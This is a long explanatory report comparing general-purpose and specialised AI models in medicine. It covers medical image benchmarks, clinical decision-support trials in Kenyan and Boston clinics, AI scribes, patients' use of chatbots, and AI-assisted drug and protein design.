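*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison. It tested GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models in September on 34 visual skills, four of them medical.

GPT-6 Astra got 86% of exam-style questions about medical images right, against 45.5% for people. The comparison model on this skill was an earlier OpenAI model, so the result shows progress among general-purpose models but not that they beat specialised ones.

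GPT-6 Astra scored 61.5 out of 100 at drawing a box around a named abnormality on a chest X-ray, while RadVLM, a specialised model, scored 81.8. At marking structures in 3D scans, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 and the specialised model scored 59.4. That specialised model uses Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and is now a weak baseline.

The largest gap was in pathology, where the models had to identify cell types on microscope images. The best general-purpose model scored 23.8, a specialised program scored 57.1 and people scored 82. GPT-6 Astra outlined the cell nuclei accurately but often assigned them to the wrong type.

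Models may get some high scores on image tests without relying much on the images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test of 200 chest X-ray questions, half of them about findings that were present. A control system that received only the text answered yes to 176 of the questions. LLaVA-Med, a small medical model, answered 197 of them, always with yes. Radiologists were more accurate than every system. A model that always says yes would score well on a test in which most of the named findings are present.

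Google's MedGemma 1.5 is a small open model with four billion parameters. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares its performance on several kinds of medical image with that of Google's much larger general-purpose models from late 2025.

| Task (score out of 100) | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on MRI scans | 64.7 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Conditions on CT scans | 61.1 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
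| Eye disease on retinal photographs | 76.8 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Questions on pathology images | 70.0 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Questions on skin photographs | 73.5 | 84.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard exam questions, with and without images | 26.4 | 74.4 | 72.8 |

Leaving aside skin photographs, the small medical model leads on three of the four kinds of specialist image and is about level on the fourth, CT. The MRI and CT test scans came from the same network of clinics as some of MedGemma's training scans, which favours it. The general-purpose models are far ahead on the exam questions, which depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning.

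ClinFusion is another small medical model with mixed results. It beat Gemini 3 Flash by 16 points on multiple-choice questions about one set of CT scans, according to *ClinFusion* (2026). But at writing full reports on scans from the same collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.4 and the larger version of ClinFusion scored 16.1.

Scores for written answers also depend on style. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's report on its own radiology model, Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest on one such measure, possibly because it did not write in the expected format.

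### Why general-purpose models fall behind, and whether they are catching up

Image resolution is part of the explanation. MedGemma shrinks each image to 896 by 896 pixels, while a mammogram can be several thousand pixels on each side, so tiny specks of calcium may disappear. An image of a microscope slide can contain billions of pixels, so MedGemma's developers cut it into tiles and use at most 126 of them, picked at random.

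A CT slice is small enough to fit the image network's input, but it records thousands of levels of density and the network accepts only 256 per colour channel. MedGemma's developers therefore put a wide range of densities in the red channel, soft tissue in the green and a narrow range for the brain in the blue. MedGemma matches or beats the larger Gemini models on most scans despite these limits, so resolution can't be the main cause of the Gemini models' weakness.

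Three-dimensional scans are harder to process because one study can contain hundreds of slices. MedGemma takes at most 85, evenly spaced, to keep memory use manageable, so it can miss a small lesion that falls between them. Frontier models are getting better at 3D scans. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 on 3D marking, far above the 46.0 of the next-best general-purpose model.

Open models still struggle with three-dimensional scans. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) compares how well they identify findings from chest CT scans and from written reports on scans, using the same ranking measure as the Norwegian mammogram study. Gemma 4, an open general-purpose model from Google, scored 0.942 with the reports and 0.732 with the scans, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model could evidently handle the medical vocabulary and had most of its difficulty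 with the images.

Zhao and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of data, because developers of general-purpose models can't collect private hospital scans from the internet. The MedGemma scores fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro leads on skin photographs, which are common online, but trails on MRI scans, retinal photographs and pathology, where most images stay in hospital archives.

A contract with a hospital might solve this, but a bigger training run on public data would not. For MedGemma 1.5, Google obtained 282,963 CT and 167,674 MRI examples from a chain of US clinics, and 605,732 chest X-rays from a hospital system in India. Any large developer could seek similar agreements and use the scans to train a general-purpose model.

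Frontier models have also been poor at locating abnormalities. *ABRA* (2026) tests AI agents that operate radiology software. GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for correctly marking findings that the researchers supplied, but 0.03 when it had to find the lesions itself. The best of the ten models scored 0.25 at finding them. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-6 Luna, a small model, which scored 0.95 on pneumonia in children's X-rays but 0.65 on the position of lines and tubes.

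Developers can also quickly improve a model's ability to mark the correct area of an image. The first MedGemma's boxes on chest X-rays overlapped with the correct area by only 3.1% on average. For version 1.5, Google trained it on about 40,000 X-rays with boxes drawn on them, and the overlap rose to 38%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 39.1%. In the test by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.5 on a similar task and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35. If progress continues at this rate, the specialised model's 20-point lead may not last long.

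### General-purpose models as ingredients

Many of the specialised models in these tests are built on general-purpose ones. MedGemma began as Gemma 3, an open general-purpose model that Google released in 2025. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the first version kept Gemma 3's architecture.

For version 1.5, Google continued the training with medical images and text. It then trained separate "teacher" models on CT scans, MRI scans and microscope slides, and had the small model imitate them and a large general-purpose teacher, a method called distillation. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) describes FOLTMed, which similarly starts from the newer Gemma 4.

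A general-purpose model can also help developers build an image system that runs without it. To train a program that detects a collapsed lung, developers need a yes or no label for every scan. The radiologist's report usually contains the answer, but in free text and often in the negative, as in "no sign of collapse". Researchers used to write rules by hand to search reports for such phrases, with new rules for each finding. A language model can label the scans for any finding without new rules, and developers then train the image network on those labels.

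Zhao and colleagues used a language model to extract diagnostic labels from their reports. Labels extracted this way contain errors, because reports omit findings and models misread them. But a very large number of slightly unreliable labels can be more useful for training than a small number of careful ones.

Models well below the frontier are good enough to extract labels from CT reports. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.934 on this task, nearly as high as Gemma 4, which has almost eight times as many parameters. MedGemma's base model dates from 2025, and MedGemma is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a hospital could use it without sending reports to an outside company.

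A stronger model, GPT-5, which was at the frontier in August 2025, wrote the training examples for Neuro-VL. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method from work in 2023, in which researchers had GPT-4 write questions and answers from the captions of ordinary photographs. It is unknown whether GPT-4 could have written usable examples from brain-scan reports, because the Michigan team built its examples only with the GPT-5 family.

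## Where have general-purpose language models improved patient care?

Much of medicine is done through language, as patients describe problems and clinicians ask questions, write notes, weigh possible causes and choose treatments. General-purpose language models can be used at every step. Researchers have tested them on written cases and in real consultations, and a few studies have checked how patients fared afterwards. The models do best on written cases, and there is much less evidence that they help patients recover better.

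### Why clinics did not use a narrower program

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added decision trees, which used no AI, to its electronic records to remind clinicians what the guidelines recommend for some common conditions. Within a year, helped by other efforts to improve quality, clinicians were following the guidelines more than 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%.

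But the trees covered only the conditions they were written for. Clinical officers see patients of all ages with a wide range of complaints, and they still made many mistakes in questioning patients, reaching a diagnosis and choosing a treatment. Task-specific systems would leave the same gap. One program might spot possible malaria in a clinician's notes and another anaemia, but neither could comment on a case its developers had not foreseen.

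A general-purpose model can already read free text about any disease, so Penda wrote instructions for GPT-4o instead of training its own model. The instructions described Penda's clinics, summarised Kenyan guidelines and gave examples of mistakes that deserve a warning. The tool doesn't depend on a particular model, so Penda can swap in another one. Specialised language models such as MedGemma could in principle do this work too, though MedGemma itself began as a general-purpose model.

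### Written cases

Goh and colleagues ran two trials, published in 2024 and 2025, in which doctors worked through written cases with either GPT-4 or their usual resources, such as reference works and web searches. One trial covered diagnosis and the other management, meaning what to do next for the patient. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) later gave the same cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering.

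| Median score | Diagnosis cases | Management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |

GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' diagnoses, although on its own it diagnosed far better than they did. It raised doctors' scores on patient management decisions by seven points, which brought them level with the model working alone.

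The same paper also tested o1-preview and GPT-4 on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88.6% of them, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. In a separate test, graders gave perfect marks for clinical reasoning to 78 of 80 written answers by o1-preview, 47 of 80 by GPT-4 and 28 of 80 by senior doctors. The journal's cases are public, so a model might have seen the answers in training, but o1-preview did about as well on cases published after its training data ended.

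The results also do not seem to depend on who graded the answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes an automated grader that re-scored the answers from five of these studies, including both trials by Goh and colleagues, and reproduced the studies' findings.

The most widely reported comparison used real patients' records. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues randomly selected 79 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They asked o1, GPT-4o and two senior doctors for possible diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and when asked to guess, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

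On arrival, when the records contain the least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 66% of patients (52), compared with 54% (43) and 48% (38) for the two doctors. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 80% and the doctors at 76% and 68%. *Science* published the final version, which covered 76 patients, in spring 2026. In that version, the model scored 67% and physicians scored 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

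This is a strong result, but it comes from a small sample at one hospital. Fortune (2026) reported that the two doctors specialised in internal medicine, not emergency care. The test also left out the decisions that take most of emergency staff's effort: who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient. The model worked from notes by people who had seen the patient. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, said that the models' diagnostic skill holds up on real clinical data, but that this does not mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

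### Real consultations

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician types. Each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though the clinician still makes the decision.

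Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and marked the errors.

After a one-month run-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one in 18 visits and a treatment error in about one in 14. Those figures imply that the doctors on the panel found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

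OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis. The panel saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote a fuller note after a warning would be rated better even if the patient got the same care. This problem matters most for history-taking, which showed the largest improvement, 32%. Panel members often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, although this would tend to hide a difference between the groups, not create one.

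Google has tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that questions patients directly. It consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no extra medical training, and software that leads the model through the stages of a medical interview. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use with 100 adults who had urgent appointments at a primary care clinic of the same Boston hospital.

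Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. The system asked about symptoms, summarised the answers so the patient could correct them, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress, but none had to. The clinician due to see the patient, not always their regular one, then received the transcript and a summary.

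Eight weeks later, the researchers checked each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and ranked it in its top three in 75%. Clinicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors' and its treatment plans about as safe. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE left them better off. The doctors could see AMIE's suggestions before they wrote their own lists, which makes the two harder to compare. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. There were no safety stops in 100 chats, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

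### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) extended the testing of AI Consult by following patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, again running on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials of generative AI to measure what happens to patients.

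Research staff phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed hospital or emergency care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic seeing 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. In absolute terms, the data are consistent with anything between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

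The trial was too small to find a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that gives advice. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

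The tool did improve the steps in care that lead to patient outcomes. Expert reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, and the model cost 4 cents, but clinicians were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly.

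A single case can look far more impressive than the average. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer at Penda says the tool made her double-check a baby with a heart murmur whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If the tool catches one such case in several thousand visits, it is well worth 4 cents a patient, but a trial of this size would probably be too small to detect the benefit. Penda's clinics also had unusually good records and regular audits before the trial, so the tool had less to correct than it might elsewhere.

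### AI note-taking

Doctors in the United States often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients, and the language-model product that has spread fastest through their clinics is the AI scribe, which writes their notes. The scribe records the conversation, converts it to text with speech recognition, and uses a language model to turn the text into a clinical note for the doctor to correct. Earlier dictation software could produce the transcript, but picking out what matters medically from a rambling conversation and laying it out as a doctor expects takes a model that can work on any topic. Singapore General Hospital built its scribe on GPT-4o without further training, and the scribe handles conversations that mix languages, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

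Randomised evidence shows smaller time savings than the popularity of the scribes would suggest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial of 238 doctors at UCLA. A third of them got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third got Nabla and the rest worked as usual. Time spent on each note fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the effect on the notes that a scribe wrote may have been larger.

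Doctors using Nabla, an AI scribe, saved 41 seconds a note, compared with 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, the difference is under eight minutes. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either of the two scribes tested. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety incident.

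Afshar, Baumann and colleagues (2026) randomised 66 clinicians in a smaller Wisconsin trial that the software company did not fund. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, they report that AI scribes reduced exhaustion and disengagement from work but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Consultant360 reports that the notes scored well for quality throughout.

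Studies with weaker designs have found larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no control group, and people who try a new tool they like may report feeling better for a while. A comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five academic centres found only modest time savings. A senior researcher quoted by Mass General Brigham thinks the time saved is unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. Doctors may also find it less tiring to correct a note than to write one, or to look at the patient instead of the screen.

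None of these studies measured whether patients' health improved. Scribes help clinicians, which is worth having when so many doctors are leaving or cutting their hours, but the studies don't show that scribes save lives.

### Why people do worse than the model they consult

The doctors in the diagnosis trial scored 76% with access to GPT-4, but would have scored about 92% by copying its answers. Members of the public do even worse. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine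 or the health service's website.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

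A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models were given the full text. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important information, and in most of those the user never supplied it. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but GPT-4o or another tested model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

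Users also had trouble using the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between migraine and a brain haemorrhage when a chatbot lists both.

The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. A person with a real headache knows how it feels, can answer follow-up questions and has more reason to try hard, but may be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the human participants but still far below 94.9%. This suggests that some of the loss comes from spreading the information over a conversation rather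 than from human carelessness.

Clinicians also don't always follow good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% in part and 23% not at all. The experts considered the clinician's choice clinically justified in only 28% of cases.

In the first month of Penda's earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult resolved hardly more of the problems behind red alerts than clinicians who never saw the alerts, and they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers then cut the delay before an answer appeared to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians, told them how they compared with colleagues and asked them to type up notes during the visit, so that advice about a prescription would arrive before the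 patient left for the pharmacy. The model remained GPT-4o, but the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from about 40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%.

### Did stronger models give better care?

None of the clinic studies above compared one generation of model with another, but their dates show how far each study's model was from the frontier.

| Study | When it ran | Model and first release | Stronger model out before the study ended | Result |
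|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August–October 2024 | GPT-4o (May 2024), Llama 3 and Command R+ (April 2024) | o1-preview, from September 2024 | Users no better than the control group |
| Korom and colleagues | January–April 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1, from December 2024 | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | April–July 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3, from April 2025 | No clear change in treatment failure |
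| Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues | April–November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | GPT-5, from August 2025 | Final diagnosis on the list in 90% of cases |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model when the AMIE study began, as was GPT-4o when the British trial began, about three weeks before o1-preview came out. The drop in errors at Penda, the best-documented gain in real clinics, came from a model that was eight months old when the study began and no longer OpenAI's strongest. Penda chose not to use slower reasoning models because a better answer is of little use if it arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient.

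Newer models are clearly better at some tasks on written cases. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 86% on management cases, compared with 42% for GPT-4, and management is closer than diagnosis to what a patient needs from a doctor. Other tasks had little left to gain. The five-point rise on diagnosis cases could easily have been due to chance, o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, and the two were about equal at estimating how likely a disease is before and after a test. Ordinary models have also caught up on much of this work. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* reports that the open model Gemma 4, like GPT-5, solves many written cases from only a fraction of the text.

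The red alerts in Kenya allow a rough estimate of how much a stronger model could have helped. If 92% of them were already sound, a stronger model could have improved at most the other 8%, whereas clinicians set aside some or all of the advice in 80% of cases. This estimate leaves out the mistakes that GPT-4o never flagged, some of which a stronger model would presumably catch. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and call their result a benchmark for its time.

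People who expect more from frontier models can reply that better models are easier to use well. A good doctor asks about a stiff neck if the patient doesn't mention it. The chatbots in the British trial mostly answered what people typed, while AMIE asked questions until it had a full history, and its patients ended up with a much better list of diagnoses. Much of that difference comes from AMIE's design, which other developers could copy with an older model, and the two studies are too different to compare directly. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher test scores in newer models will help real users or just widen the gap between test scores and users' results.

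Newer products have not solved the problem so far. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. The paper's own test found that OpenEvidence, a product for doctors, leans towards caution.

A more radical option is to let the model decide without a doctor. If GPT-4 alone scores 92% and doctors using it score 76%, this might give a clinic better diagnoses, and in places with 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, patients often have no doctor anyway. The model would need to be far more reliable than a tool that only warns, so its strength would matter much more. None of these studies tested this, since clinicians saw every patient in Kenya and a physician watched every chat in Boston. Rodman doubts that current models could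 manage without clinicians, because the models cannot examine a patient, hear hesitation in a voice or phone a relative for missing information.

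## Does the search for new medicines need general-purpose models?

The gains measured so far come from finding diseases sooner and using existing treatments better. Josh Cason's objection to a pause was about people whose illnesses have no good treatment yet and who need new medicines. Specialised models have sped up the early steps of finding new medicines, and general-purpose models began to do some of this work in 2025 and 2026. The longest steps, testing in animals and people, have changed much less.

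### From a target to an approved drug

The search for a new medicine usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity helps cause the disease. Most drugs work by attaching to a target and blocking it or changing what it does.

| Step | What researchers do | AI that has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Look through patients' tissue data and earlier research for a protein worth blocking | Specialised systems that rank genes |
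| Find a molecule | Design or search for molecules that attach to the target | AlphaFold, specialised generative models and, recently, general-purpose models |
| Refine the molecule | Change it until the body absorbs it, keeps it long enough and tolerates it | Specialised models that predict toxicity |
| Test in cells and animals | Check that it works and does no serious harm | Machine learning that analyses the results |
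| Run clinical trials | Check safety in a small group (phase I), look for signs of benefit in patients (phase II), then compare it with a placebo or standard care in a larger group (phase III) | Software that predicts how trials will turn out |

A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) point out that the whole process can take more than a decade, and that a poor choice of target often becomes apparent only in phase II, years later. Choosing a better target could therefore save more time and money than faster chemistry.

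### AlphaFold

A protein is a long string of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape determines what can attach to the protein, so chemists who know the shape can design a molecule to fit it. Measuring a shape in the laboratory is slow. The AI news site Transformer describes doctoral students who spent much of their twenties getting a handful of proteins to stay still enough to examine under a microscope.

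AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. It also compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists had been depositing measured shapes for about fifty years. Each entry gave the engineers a sequence and the shape AlphaFold should predict for it, and biologists already knew how to check new predictions in the laboratory.

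In July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for the proteins of the human body. Its creators won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. AlphaFold is a specialised model, and its success depended at least as much on the archive of known protein structures it was trained on as on the design of its network.

A chemist cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking that protein would help a patient. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, which uses AlphaFold, estimated that structure prediction makes up perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery.

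### Rentosertib

Of the drugs produced with specialised generative models, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the furthest along in development. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years after diagnosis.

Ren and colleagues describe how Insilico found it. A system called PandaOmics searched for a target using molecular measurements from patients' tissue, maps of which proteins interact, and the text of scientific papers, trial records and grant applications. Several methods each ranked the genes, and the system combined the rankings. To check this approach, the engineers had trained the models on data from before a certain date and tested whether they picked out the targets that drug companies took up afterwards.

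For fibrosis, the team restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off. The top-ranked target was TNIK. Biologists had linked it to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

A second system, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit TNIK. It started from TNIK structures that other scientists had already measured with X-rays, so rentosertib did not depend on AlphaFold. The team asked for molecules that would sit in the pocket where TNIK binds its fuel, form a bond at one chosen point and reach into a deeper cavity next to the pocket. These cavities differ more between kinases than the fuel pockets do, so a molecule that fills one is less likely to block the wrong enzyme. Chemists made and tested the most promising molecules. The first ones attached strongly to TNIK, but they hardly dissolved and liver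 enzymes broke them down quickly. Further rounds of changes fixed these problems well enough to produce rentosertib.

Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for formal safety tests. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time at three to five years. The company also reports a cost of about $150,000, and another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution about both figures. If the 18 months is right, AI saved between 1.5 and 3.5 years.

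The drug then went through trials at the ordinary pace. A phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers raised no serious concern. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, Insilico then randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks in phase IIa, while they kept taking their usual medicines. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose (60 milligrams) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Doctors regard a change of about 80 millilitres as large enough to matter to a patient.

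That is a promising result from a very small trial. The 71 patients were in four groups of about 18, so a few unusual patients could have moved a group's average a good deal, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. According to McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, Insilico has now started a phase III trial with 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, each treated for 52 weeks. The main outcome is how fast patients' lung capacity declines over the year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken a dose. Results cannot arrive before autumn 2027, and will probably take longer because the other patients have to enrol first.

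PandaOmics includes generative pretrained transformers (GPTs) among its components. But Insilico's international patent application for the molecule came out in 2022, and the company must have written it before ChatGPT appeared that November. Any language models used to help pick the target were far weaker than today's ordinary ones.

Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. Rentosertib could be the first, but if it fails in phase III, as other drugs for this disease have, patients will not have benefited from the 18 months.

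### General-purpose models and protein design

Many medicines, including antibodies, are proteins, and researchers can now design new proteins by computer. One of the best-known tools is RFdiffusion, a specialised model from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker's team described a third version in *Science* in October 2026, and the model is open source, according to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026).

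Earlier tools mostly arranged whole amino acids, whereas the new version places individual atoms. This matters for enzymes, which work only if certain atoms are at the right distances and angles. 张 (2026), in *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质*, a Chinese news article, reports that the new version outperformed its predecessor on 37 of 41 known enzyme sites and ran about ten times faster. Two of its enzymes also worked in the laboratory. One breaks down a toxic organophosphate, and the other cuts a protein fragment involved in a disease that leaves harmful deposits in tissue.

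OpenAI tested its general-purpose models on this kind of work and published the results in November 2026 as *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five targets and designed small proteins to attach to them. For one target, the model first described how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow this. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

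The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. oaoage's Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists at least one success for every target, but 18 for one target and only one for another. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-6.2 is ahead.

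In the second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing proteins. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) attached to the target. Of 272 altered fragments of five antibody drugs, 179 could still bind. These rates are much higher partly because the starting proteins already worked.

OpenAI also ran tests by computer alone. In one, the task was to design proteins around a fixed structural feature. An unreleased OpenAI research model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts and RFdiffusion in 27.8%, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and DiffDock-L, a specialised program, 50%. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised some of the test material, and they remain weak at AlphaFold's task of predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence.

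The unreleased model's score is the report's most interesting figure for the dispute about caps, because it suggests that general-purpose models may overtake specialised ones at this job through scale alone, and that a cap set just below that model could have prevented this. It is less clear whether patients would lose anything from such a cap. At least three of the five targets in the binding experiment (VEGF-A, PD-L1 and IL-17A) already have approved antibody drugs. Binding to a target is also an early step, and the designs have not yet been tested for binding to other proteins, stability, the intended effect or safety.

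Like MedGemma, GPT-4b micro is a specialised model built from a general-purpose one. OpenAI developed it with the company Retro Biosciences by further training a smaller version of GPT-4o on protein data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that, in laboratory cells, proteins redesigned by the model raised markers of stem-cell reprogramming more than 50-fold over the natural versions.

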